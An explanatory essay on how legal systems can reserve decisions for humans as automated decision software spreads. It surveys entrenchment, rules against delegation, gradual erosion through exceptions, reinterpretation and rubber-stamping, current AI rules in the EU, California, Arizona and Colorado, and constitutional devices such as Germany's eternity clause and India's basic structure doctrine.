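# Keeping decisions in human hands: legal entrenchment, rules against delegation, and gradual automation

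## What does it mean to entrench a decision that only humans may make?

Laws have long specified who must make certain decisions. A judge sends a defendant to prison, a minister signs an extradition order, and a doctor certifies a death. For most of legal history, lawmakers did not need to specify that the judge or doctor must be human, because only humans could do these jobs. Governments now use software to help decide bail, immigration cases, welfare eligibility and child protection referrals, and some lawmakers have begun to state the requirement explicitly, as the European Union did in its data protection law.

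Lawyers have long experience of protecting rules from later lawmakers and of stopping officials from delegating their powers, but much less of keeping machines out of decisions. Whether the older techniques can also keep machines out depends on what a rule reserving a decision for humans protects, and on how people lose what it protects.

### The basic terms

Suppose a welfare statute requires that an officer of the agency decide whether to stop a person's payments. That is a **reserved decision**, meaning one that a rule requires a human or a named human office to make.

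One argument for reserving decisions for humans rests on accountability and legitimacy. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describe a "non-delegable core" of government decisions: those that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance. They argue that a human must make these decisions even where software would produce good answers, because the public can sanction or remove an official but not a program. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. Officials progressively removed human review from its automated debt notices, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity that people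 should have the final say wherever someone's liberty or life opportunities are at stake. *When Not to Automate* (2026) makes a safety argument about organisations generally: once staff stop doing a task, the organisation loses the unwritten know-how it would need to recover when the automation fails.

**Entrenchment** means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. The United States Constitution is the standard example, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Entrenchment is a matter of degree. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, calls it relative, because if a bare majority can change most laws, a law that takes two-thirds to change is entrenched by comparison.

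In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the legal scholars Levinson and Sachs (2015) treat a rule as entrenched when something, not necessarily a legal procedure, stops a present majority from changing it. Laws against homicide have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them, so their long life doesn't show that they are entrenched. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension programme, by an ordinary vote, but on the usual account it does not dare, because the programme created a large group of beneficiaries who defend it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment. A decision reserved for humans might gain similar protection if, for example, the officers who make it have a strong union.

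**Delegation** means letting another person, body or system exercise a power one holds. For example, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows EU lawmakers to let the European Commission supplement or amend the "non-essential elements" of a law. The welfare agency would be delegating if it let a program stop payments on its own. Entrenchment does not settle whether an official may delegate, because a legislature could put the sentence about the officer beyond amendment and still leave open whether the officer may pass the work on.

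**Gradual erosion** is the loss of a protection through many small changes, none of which would count as abolishing it. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) opens with the example of the British House of Lords. Parliament never abolished the House, but it cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary peers at the turn of the century. Many people would call those changes improvements, and the same process can weaken good institutions as well as bad ones.

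### Which rules outrank which

How safe a reserved decision is depends first of all on where somebody wrote it down.

| Where the rule stands | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Constitution | Usually the legislature by a supermajority, often with the consent of voters or member states |
| Treaty | The states that joined it, under the treaty's own amendment procedure |
| Statute | The legislature, normally by simple majority |
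| Regulation | The government or agency that holds rule-making power under a statute |
| Agency directive | The agency or ministry that issued it |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement |
| Company policy | The company's management |

The order varies somewhat between legal systems, and the rank of treaties varies most. In the EU, agreements with outside countries take precedence over the EU's own legislation. In the United States, a later federal statute can override an earlier treaty within domestic law. Contracts and company policies rank lowest because they bind only the people who made or accepted them, and a statute can generally override them.

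Lawyers resolve conflicts between rules with a few standard principles, which *Towards a Hierarchy of Legal Acts in the European Union?* (2005) lists for EU law. A lower rule must respect the higher rule it rests on. Between rules of the same kind, the later one prevails, and a specific rule prevails over a general one. These last two principles leave a reserved decision in an ordinary statute vulnerable. Suppose that five years later the legislature passes a fraud statute with a clause that lets software suspend payments when fraud is suspected. Because the clause is both later and more specific, it prevails even if it never mentions the officer.

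An American legislature cannot protect a statute from repeal by declaring it permanent. The US Supreme Court treats as an axiom the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". *Legislative Entrenchment* (Vermeule and Posner, 2002) sets out this principle and argues against it. As long as the principle stands, formal entrenchment has to come from a higher level of law than the statute.

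Rules that are hard to change usually rank high in the legal order, but not always. Gilbert collects examples from well below the constitutional level. The Minneapolis city council needs a unanimous vote to amend the city charter by ordinance. The compact behind Washington's metro system can change only if every signatory agrees. Companies, churches and homeowners' associations write supermajority rules into their governing documents. So a hospital or a bank could entrench a decision reserved for humans against its own managers, though not against the legislature.

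### Four ways to lose a reserved decision

The plainest way to end the requirement is **repeal or amendment**. The legislature strikes out the sentence about the officer, or changes "must decide" to "may decide". The change is public, and opponents know what to vote against.

Lawmakers can also leave the sentence unchanged and add exceptions. They might let software stop payments below a small sum, then below a larger one, then in suspected fraud cases, then during a staffing emergency. Each exception has a reason, but after enough of them the officer decides only the remaining cases.

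In **reinterpretation**, the text stays the same but its key words take on a new meaning. A court or the agency's lawyers might accept that an officer "decides" by approving 500 cases with one click, or by approving the settings of the program that handles them.

Lastly, there is **rubber-stamping**, where the officer still signs but no longer forms a judgment, so the machine in effect decides. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares it with the *piaoni* system of Ming China, in which court officials drafted the emperor's replies and the emperor approved them in vermilion ink. Whoever writes the draft largely determines which options the decision-maker considers. Rejecting a draft is also more work than accepting it, because the human then has to come up with an alternative. Better software does not solve this problem. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *The Non-Delegable Core* that the more a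 system surpasses human ability, the less able people are to oversee it meaningfully.

The four match a classification that political scientists already use. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish displacement (new rules replace the old), layering (new rules are added on top of or alongside the old), conversion (people put unchanged rules to new uses) and drift (unchanged rules have a different effect because their surroundings change). Rubber-stamping fits least well. It is drift if officers stop judging because their caseload has grown too large, but closer to conversion if a manager tells them to approve by default.

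Entrenchment in the classical sense protects the text by directly blocking repeal and amendment. Its effect on the other three is much less certain.

Entrenchment helps somewhat against exceptions. A lawmaker who wants to write an exception into the entrenched sentence itself must go through the hard procedure. But if the exception is in another law, someone has to bring a case, and a court has to find that the new law contradicts the higher rule. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary supplementary pensions alongside, because this left the old scheme unchanged and there was nothing to veto.

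Gilbert argues that entrenchment makes legal changes smaller as well as rarer. In his example, a tax rate is 1 percent and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 percent. Under majority rule they may well raise it to 10, since two of the three prefer 10 to 1. Under a unanimity rule the most cautious legislator has a veto, so they can agree on little more than 2. If their preferences later shift to 3, 11 and 21, they can move to 3, and the process repeats. The same reasoning applies to the percentage of benefit cases that software may decide alone. If opinion keeps moving towards automation, a unanimity rule replaces one large, visible repeal with a long series of small, lawful amendments. The officer keeps more of the work for longer, but people are less likely to notice the loss.

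This is a model, not a finding about actual constitutions, and the repeating pattern depends on opinion moving steadily in one direction. Gilbert also assumes that officials comply with entrenched law and that the law changes only through formal amendment. These simplifications are reasonable for his purpose, but they leave out reinterpretation and rubber-stamping.

The two accounts differ on reinterpretation. Mahoney and Thelen expect strong veto powers to hinder it, because people with a veto can often block a new practice as well as a new text. Gilbert observes that a text that is hard to amend gives judges more room to reinterpret it, since the legislature cannot easily overrule their reading. Both can be right about different vetoes. An amendment lock lets the defenders of a reserved decision veto changes to the wording but not a court's reading of it, and for a constitutional rule the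 court's reading is what matters.

Classical entrenchment does least to prevent rubber-stamping. Mahoney and Thelen predict how an institution will change from whether its defenders can block change and how much discretion the people applying its rules have. Where defenders can block change, the theory predicts layering if discretion is narrow and drift if it is wide. Entrenchment helps defenders block change, and deciding whether to stop somebody's benefits involves a good deal of discretion. If the theory holds, an entrenched rule reserving such a decision for humans is therefore more likely to decay in practice than to be repealed. The theory rests on historical case studies, so it suggests which outcome is more likely but not by how much.

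### Ten officers and a thousand cases

The welfare agency employs ten officers, who each work eight hours (480 minutes) a day without a break. Its software produces 1,000 recommendations a day, and an officer must decide every case. Together the officers have 4,800 minutes, or 4.8 minutes per case, which is tight but enough to open the file, check the reason for the recommendation and sometimes disagree with it.

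Then the number of cases grows tenfold, to 10,000, while the law and the number of staff stay the same. The same 4,800 minutes of staff time now allow about 29 seconds per case.

This can happen without the agency planning it. A caseload that grows 26 percent a year increases tenfold in a decade. In the first year the time per case falls from 4.8 minutes to 3.8, and no one reviewing that year's budget would see the lost minute as the end of human decision-making. By the end of the decade, the agency would need 100 officers to restore the 4.8 minutes. Without that increase, the ten officers could give 1,000 cases proper attention and sign the other 9,000 unread.

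This pattern is common in ordinary regulation. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, cite minimum wages that lose value to inflation, and regulatory agencies where the number of inspectors doesn't keep pace with the population or the activities they inspect. They note that lawmakers who foresee the problem try to write in automatic updates, such as indexing a benefit to prices. The invented welfare statute has no such provision tying the number of officers to the number of cases.

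The loss is also hard to detect from a single case. An inspector who pulled any one of the 10,000 files would see the signature of a named officer, who is still formally answerable for the result. Engin and colleagues make a similar point about automated decisions, each of which may be open to challenge and pass inspection while the accumulated pattern would not. The signature might satisfy someone who wants a human to decide only so that there is a person to blame. But Engin and colleagues describe a reviewer who lacks the capacity to contest the machine as the form of accountability without its substance. The arrangement does even less to meet the safety argument for human decisions, because an officer with 29 seconds per file is not maintaining the skill to manage without the software.

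Even if the lawmakers had put the sentence in the constitution at the start and required unanimity to amend it, the officers would still have 29 seconds.

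## Which decisions do AI rules reserve for humans today, and who can change those rules?

The invented welfare statute is stricter than most real rules about AI because it requires an officer to decide every case. Some real rules require only that a human can step in, and others let the software decide but give the affected person a right to ask for a human afterwards.

The table lists the main civilian rules that, as of December 2026, are in force or have been enacted to take effect later. It leaves out Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, an older rule that restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement.

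| Rule | What it requires, with its key words | Remedy | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems; two people confirm a remote biometric match | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Parliament by majority and Council by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal |
| California SB 947 (discipline and dismissal) | Employers "shall not rely solely" on software | $500 penalty per violation, plus court orders | Majority of each house, and the governor |
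| California SB 1120 (health insurance) | "Only" a physician or other qualified professional decides medical necessity | Penalties from state regulators | Majority of each house, and the governor |
| Arizona HB 2175 (health insurance) | A medical director individually reviews each denial based on medical necessity | Action by the state insurance regulator | Majority of each house, and the governor |
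| Colorado SB 26-189 (jobs, housing, credit and other fields) | Human review on request, where software did "materially influence" an adverse decision | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the fault | Majority of each house, and the governor; the attorney general can clarify the key words |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | A health professional reviews a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it | Patient appeals and federal sanctions on the insurer | The federal agency, after public notice and comment |
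| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Internal government measures | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

### Europe's oversight duty and its delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess eligibility for welfare or help to examine asylum claims. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

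Article 14 guarantees that a human can intervene in a decision, but it doesn't require a human to make it. For example, a benefits agency could let software stop payments while a trained officer watched, with the power to reverse any of its decisions. Data protection law might forbid that arrangement, but Article 14 alone probably would not.

One paragraph of the article comes much closer to reserving a decision for humans. In remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the same paragraph lets EU or national law drop the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are the fields where a false match can do the most harm, and a national parliament can make the exception by ordinary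 legislation. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, sets a firmer rule. When police use live facial recognition in public places, no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the delay was meant to ensure that technical standards and support were ready first. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, approved it on 29 June. Its *Draft Minutes* (2026) record no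 votes against and no abstentions.

The final dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems and a year for products, because the original Act had already given products until August 2027. The EU published the new regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

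Some of the package's other changes will outlast the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a developer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. The 2024 Act set a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The package also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products count as high-risk.

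The requirements for AI in machinery are moving to a lower level of law. Until now they were in the Act, but by August 2028 the Commission will write them into the machinery rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. They include the human oversight duty, which the Commission will be able to revise later without a new Act, although Parliament or the Council can object.

The legislature did refuse one transfer of power. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on its own later finding that standards were ready, but according to Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council both insisted on fixed dates.

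### California's ban on dismissal by software alone

California took two attempts to enact a rule about firing. The legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a successor in February 2026. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

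SB 947 distinguishes three degrees of reliance on software (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must have a human corroborate the output, and it must tell the employee in writing that it did so. It may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. If the software plays a smaller part, the duties to corroborate and notify do not apply.

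Much depends on what counts as relying "primarily" on a system. SB 7 used the same two words, and the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) found no clear guidance on where to draw the line between them. SB 947 partly compensates by putting a burden of proof on the employer. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The corroboration requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it, as an alternative to consulting personnel files or interviewing witnesses.

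Enforcement is fairly weak. An employer that dismissed 200 people based on a score alone would face $100,000 in civil penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation, although a court could add punitive damages. Legislators removed a provision in the first draft that would have let workers sue for damages. They also dropped the bill's protection in cases of "deactivation", the usual term for shutting a gig worker out of an app, and replaced a right to a year's worth of one's own data with a right to a description of it. These changes were ordinary bargaining and may well have been needed to avoid a second veto. They weren't erosion in the strict sense, since no protection yet existed to erode.

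A union can also waive the whole statute for its members in a collective agreement, if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects them from algorithmic management in some other way. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that one of the other AI bills Newsom signed that week bars lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI.

### Rules for clinicians

The strictest wording in the table comes from health insurance laws. Insurers use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and they usually won't pay for one judged unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids the software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide whether care is necessary, after considering the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175,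 in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, to exercise independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Like the invented welfare statute, these two laws assign the decision to a named office, and Arizona's wording is also meant to prevent rubber-stamping. Neither law limits how many cases a clinician may handle in a day, so clinicians could still be as rushed as the officers who had 29 seconds per file.

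### Colorado replaces its law before it takes effect

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on high-risk AI in May 2024. It imposed a duty of care on developers and users, required impact assessments, and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and the US Justice Department sued as well.

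The replacement bill, SB 26-189, is dated 1 May 2026. It passed on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 Act will therefore never take effect. The new statute applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

SB 26-189 allows software to make what it calls "consequential decisions" in fields including employment, housing, lending and public benefits. A company must tell people that it uses software in such decisions, explain the software's role after an adverse outcome, and offer human review to those who ask. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these notices replace the old duties of care and risk assessments.

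This may not have weakened the human's role, although the history suggests it did. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the law firm Mintz considers the new trigger broader than the old one. The 2024 Act applied where AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The new test requires only that the output affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, so a company cannot escape the law just by keeping a human reviewer.

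The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output, and must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". But the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act let a company refuse human review if it was technically impossible or if an appeal would harm the consumer, whereas the new bill lets it refuse because review costs too much. The cost of human time is the main reason companies automate decisions.

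The statute has wide exceptions. It treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate insurance law, and it exempts most healthcare bodies except in their role as employers. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, much like the fraud clause that defeated the purpose of the invented welfare statute. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and the legislature funded 0.4 of a full-time post for the work. The statute allows 60 days to fix a violation, but this allowance expires in 2030 unless lawmakers renew it.

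### Could federal law displace the state rules?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this **pre-emption**. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer pre-emption where a state rule conflicts with a federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it appears to have meant to exclude state rules.

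The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law unrelated to AI, limits the clinician rules because it largely stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Most Americans with insurance through a job are in such plans, so the California and Arizona laws generally do not protect them.

Attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws as such have so far failed, and the other attempts have come from the executive branch. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funding for states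 with laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly pre-empt a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. The group is right about the order, which cannot repeal a state statute by itself. An agency can pre-empt state law, but only within authority that Congress has given it, and no court had ruled on the commission's theory by the end of November 2026. Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which rewrote its law while the federal suit was pending, although industry criticism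 and a state working group also pushed for changes.

A federal statute could override state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft from two House members that would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The House sponsors' bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but preserve state rules for those who deploy or use AI.

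That distinction matters for reserved decisions because SB 947 binds employers, the clinician laws bind insurers, and Colorado's right to human review binds the companies that use the software. On a plain reading, the FRONTIER Act would leave all of these rules in place. Colorado's documentation requirements for developers are at greater risk. If a court read "developer" broadly, the Act could also displace rules that bind, for instance, an employer that builds its own scoring tool.

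One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that the federal rules set a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. So far, no federal statute directed at AI has overridden any of the state rules in the table.

### How hard are the rules to change?

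Most of these rules are in ordinary law, and the American ones are no harder to repeal than any other statute. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists the required vote as 21, a bare majority of the 40 senators. A repeal would need the same, plus a majority in the Assembly and the governor's signature. A veto stopped SB 7, and a governor who supports SB 947 could likewise veto its repeal while in office, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override.

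In practice, passing laws is harder in Congress, because most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. That threshold protects the state rules from federal override, but it would also make it harder to put them into federal law.

Changing the EU's AI Act takes a qualified majority in the Council rather than a simple one, normally 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. That counts as entrenchment by Gilbert's relative standard, but it gave Article 14 little protection. Its postponement went from proposal to publication in about eight months, and no government voted against it.

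Officials can often change these rules without amending the statute. Colorado's attorney general may clarify "materially influence" by rule, including through presumptions and examples, after a public hearing. The European Commission may revise the AI Act's list of high-risk uses by delegated act. In Canada and in Medicare Advantage, the private-insurer branch of the American health programme for older people, the executive wrote the whole rule and can rewrite it.

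One of the few exceptions is Proposition 24, a privacy act that California voters approved in 2020. It directs a state agency to regulate automated decision-making technology. The legislature can amend the act by simple majority, but only to further its purpose of protecting privacy. Voters would have to approve a bill that merely weakened it. This limit protects the instruction to regulate, but not the regulations the agency writes. The agency's draft covered software that substantially facilitates a human decision. In 2025 the agency narrowed it, and the final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces such a decision.

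Courts have produced the other exceptions by interpreting constitutional texts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice reviewed a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data and held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a person to re-examine any automated match individually before officials act against a passenger. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, so no ordinary majority can remove that requirement, and every member state must ratify a treaty amendment. France's Constitutional Council held in 2018 that officials may not base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control. Changing the French constitution requires the agreement of both chambers, followed by approval in a referendum or by three-fifths of Parliament in joint session.

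Both rulings are narrow. One concerns passenger data, and the other lets French officials automate decisions with software whose rules they control and can explain. Neither constitutional text mentions algorithms. Judges derived these protections from general rights and could still weaken them by reinterpreting those rights.

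## How do constitutions put a rule beyond ordinary amendment?

A country that wanted firmer protection than the French and EU rulings give could write the reserved decision into its constitution and make that provision hard to change. Drafters have devised ways to do this since the eighteenth century, and most constitutions combine several.

### Making amendment slow and difficult

The most common method is to require a supermajority, which gives a minority a veto. Article V of the US Constitution requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, so 13 of the 50 can block one. The 13 smallest states have less than 5 percent of the population. Congress has proposed 33 amendments since 1789 and the states have ratified 27, according to *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022) in the Constitution Annotated, a Congressional Research Service commentary.

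Some constitutions require the legislature to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between. In Sweden, a simple majority is enough, but parliament has to pass the same text before and after a general election. A government that wanted to amend the constitution to remove a human decision-maker would have to face the voters before the second vote.

Other countries put amendments to a referendum. An Australian amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states, and only 8 of 45 proposals have succeeded. In *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*, Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) explain referendums and supermajorities as attempts to make amendment resemble the founding of the constitution. They add that a country's political culture can block a change even when the procedure allows it, much like the functional entrenchment that protects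 Social Security.

Some constitutions impose a waiting period before they can be amended. Greece allows no new revision until five years after the last one. The French constitution of 1791 ruled out amendment for ten years and then required three successive legislatures to agree, though revolutionaries overthrew it within a year. A compulsory wait helps against gradual erosion because it limits how often anyone can amend. In Gilbert's model, the share of cases that software may decide alone rises a little each time opinion shifts. A five-year wait would not stop the rise, but the rise would happen in fewer and larger steps, which people are more likely to notice.

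The last of these devices requires the consent of the party that the rule protects. Under Article V, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees. Roger Sherman of Connecticut warned the Constitutional Convention that three-quarters of the states might combine against the small ones, and the delegates accepted the clause without debate. Requiring consent suits the Senate because each state has a government that can refuse. People whose benefits a program might stop have no such body to refuse for them. A drafter could give the veto to the judges or doctors who make a reserved decision, but they would be defending their own jobs as well as the public, and those interests are not always the same.

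### Germany's eternity clause

An **eternity clause** forbids any majority from amending certain provisions or principles. The best-known is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Its drafters had seen the Nazis use the Enabling Act of 1933, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Parliament had passed that act by the two-thirds majority the Weimar constitution required.

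The clause makes most sense when read with the two paragraphs before it. Paragraph 1 permits amendment only by a law that expressly changes the text of the Basic Law. In the Weimar period, parliament could depart from the constitution by a two-thirds vote without changing its text, so a reader could not tell which parts still applied. Under paragraph 1, parliament could not hide an exception to a constitutional rule in a fraud statute. Paragraph 2 requires an amendment to win the support of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit.

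Paragraph 3 declares amendments "inadmissible", however large the majority, if they affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making federal law, or "the principles laid down" in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, separates its powers and binds them to law.

That last phrase protects principles, not wording, and it leaves out Articles 2 to 19, which contain most of the fundamental rights. Article 104 of the Basic Law already reserves for judges the decision on whether the state may keep someone in detention. Article 79(3) does not mention Article 104, so a two-thirds majority could amend Article 104 unless the amendment also affected human dignity or the separation of powers. Abolishing judges' control over detention would almost certainly affect one of these,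 but letting software extend a detention by a day until a judge was free might not.

Where the clause does apply, it is very strong. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, held that nobody may weigh the principle of democracy against other legal interests. Most constitutional rights can be weighed in this way, usually against interests such as efficiency. The court reasoned that the people never gave their representatives a mandate to change these principles.

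The court has also used the abstract principles to reserve a specific decision. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, held that Germany may not transfer to the EU the Bundestag's decision on whether to send troops abroad. Joint command centres and a shared pool of forces are allowed, as long as the Bundestag votes on each deployment. The clause can therefore keep a decision with a named body without mentioning that decision, but it reserves only the vote, and other people may do all the planning that leads up to it. The court has been more lenient in its rulings on surveillance.

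Even this clause can lapse, because under Article 146 the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day a new constitution, freely adopted by the German people, takes effect.

### India's unwritten limits

India's constitution has no eternity clause. Parliament can amend it if two-thirds of those voting in each house agree and they make up a majority of that house's members. Amendments on some subjects must also be ratified by half of the state legislatures. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not use this power to cut back fundamental rights. Parliament responded in 1971 with an amendment giving itself the power to amend any provision.

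Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was contesting the state's land reform laws, and his case became the test of that amendment. In April 1973 the judges ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any article, but not in a way that altered the constitution's "basic structure". Much of the argument rested on the meaning of "amend", since something that has been amended should still be the same thing afterwards. The judges listed different elements of the basic structure, including democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers.

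In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Roznai (2017) traces part of the reasoning to the German scholar Dietrich Conrad. One of the judges quoted Conrad's view that an amending body cannot change the "fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority".

The doctrine can cover threats that no drafter foresaw, possibly including automated decisions, but nobody knows what it covers until a court rules.

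### Why an amendment could be unconstitutional

Roznai argues that an amendment can be unconstitutional, even though it becomes part of the constitution and a later rule normally prevails over an earlier one of the same rank. In his view, the amendment and the original rule differ in rank because they come from different sources. The people make a constitution through what he calls the primary constituent power. They then delegate to bodies such as parliaments a secondary power to amend it. Like any agent or trustee, those bodies must stay within their instructions.

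The amending body must obey any limits written in the constitution, such as Article 79(3). It must also respect an unwritten limit, because a power to amend the constitution does not include a power to destroy or replace it.

Roznai found that 17 percent of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 contained unamendable provisions, compared with 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. Hein (2017), in the review *Yaniv Roznai, Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, calls the book's collection of 742 constitutions impressive but incomplete. The figures do not measure whether the provisions worked, and a clause protecting a single institution counts as much as one protecting democracy.

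Roznai argues that an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, because only the primary power can bind the secondary one. His example is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1861 to bar itself forever from abolishing slavery. Even if the states had ratified it, a later amendment could have removed it. Most of today's constitutions predate automated decisions, so a clause reserving decisions for humans would nearly always be added by amendment. On Roznai's view, such a clause could be hard to change but not unamendable, unless a country wrote it into a new constitution or a court found the principle already present in the old one.

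Hein objects to the unwritten limits because drafters who wanted them could have written them down, and because judges can fit almost anything under a constitution's "principles" or "spirit". Stone (2018), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, argues that Roznai's form of argument cannot fully justify the doctrine. The comparison with an agent is more convincing when a parliament amends alone than when the voters, who are supposed to be the principal, approve the change themselves. Roznai largely concedes this in a later refinement, *Amendment Power, Constituent Power, and Popular Sovereignty*, which proposes a spectrum on which an amending procedure faces fewer limits the more closely it resembles the people making a constitution.

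### Two amendments that courts stopped

India's Supreme Court has used the basic structure doctrine to defend judges' control over judicial appointments. The constitution requires the president to consult the Chief Justice on these appointments, and in 1993 the court read "consultation" as giving senior judges the final say. In 2014 Parliament passed an amendment, with no votes against, that moved appointments to a commission of three judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Sixteen state legislatures ratified the amendment. Under the accompanying statute, any two members of the commission could block a candidate.

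In October 2015 the court struck it down by four votes to one. The majority held that judicial independence is part of the basic structure and that the commission would take away the judges' decisive role. The ruling was a complete success as enforcement, since the old arrangement survived near-unanimous opposition in Parliament. It is harder to defend as an example of judicial restraint, because the judges were protecting a power they had given themselves by interpretation.

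European courts have been slower to enforce unwritten limits on constitutional amendment. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, identify a Slovak ruling of January 2019 as the first in Europe to invalidate an amendment for breaching such limits. The case concerned security vetting of judges, so here too a court was protecting the judiciary.

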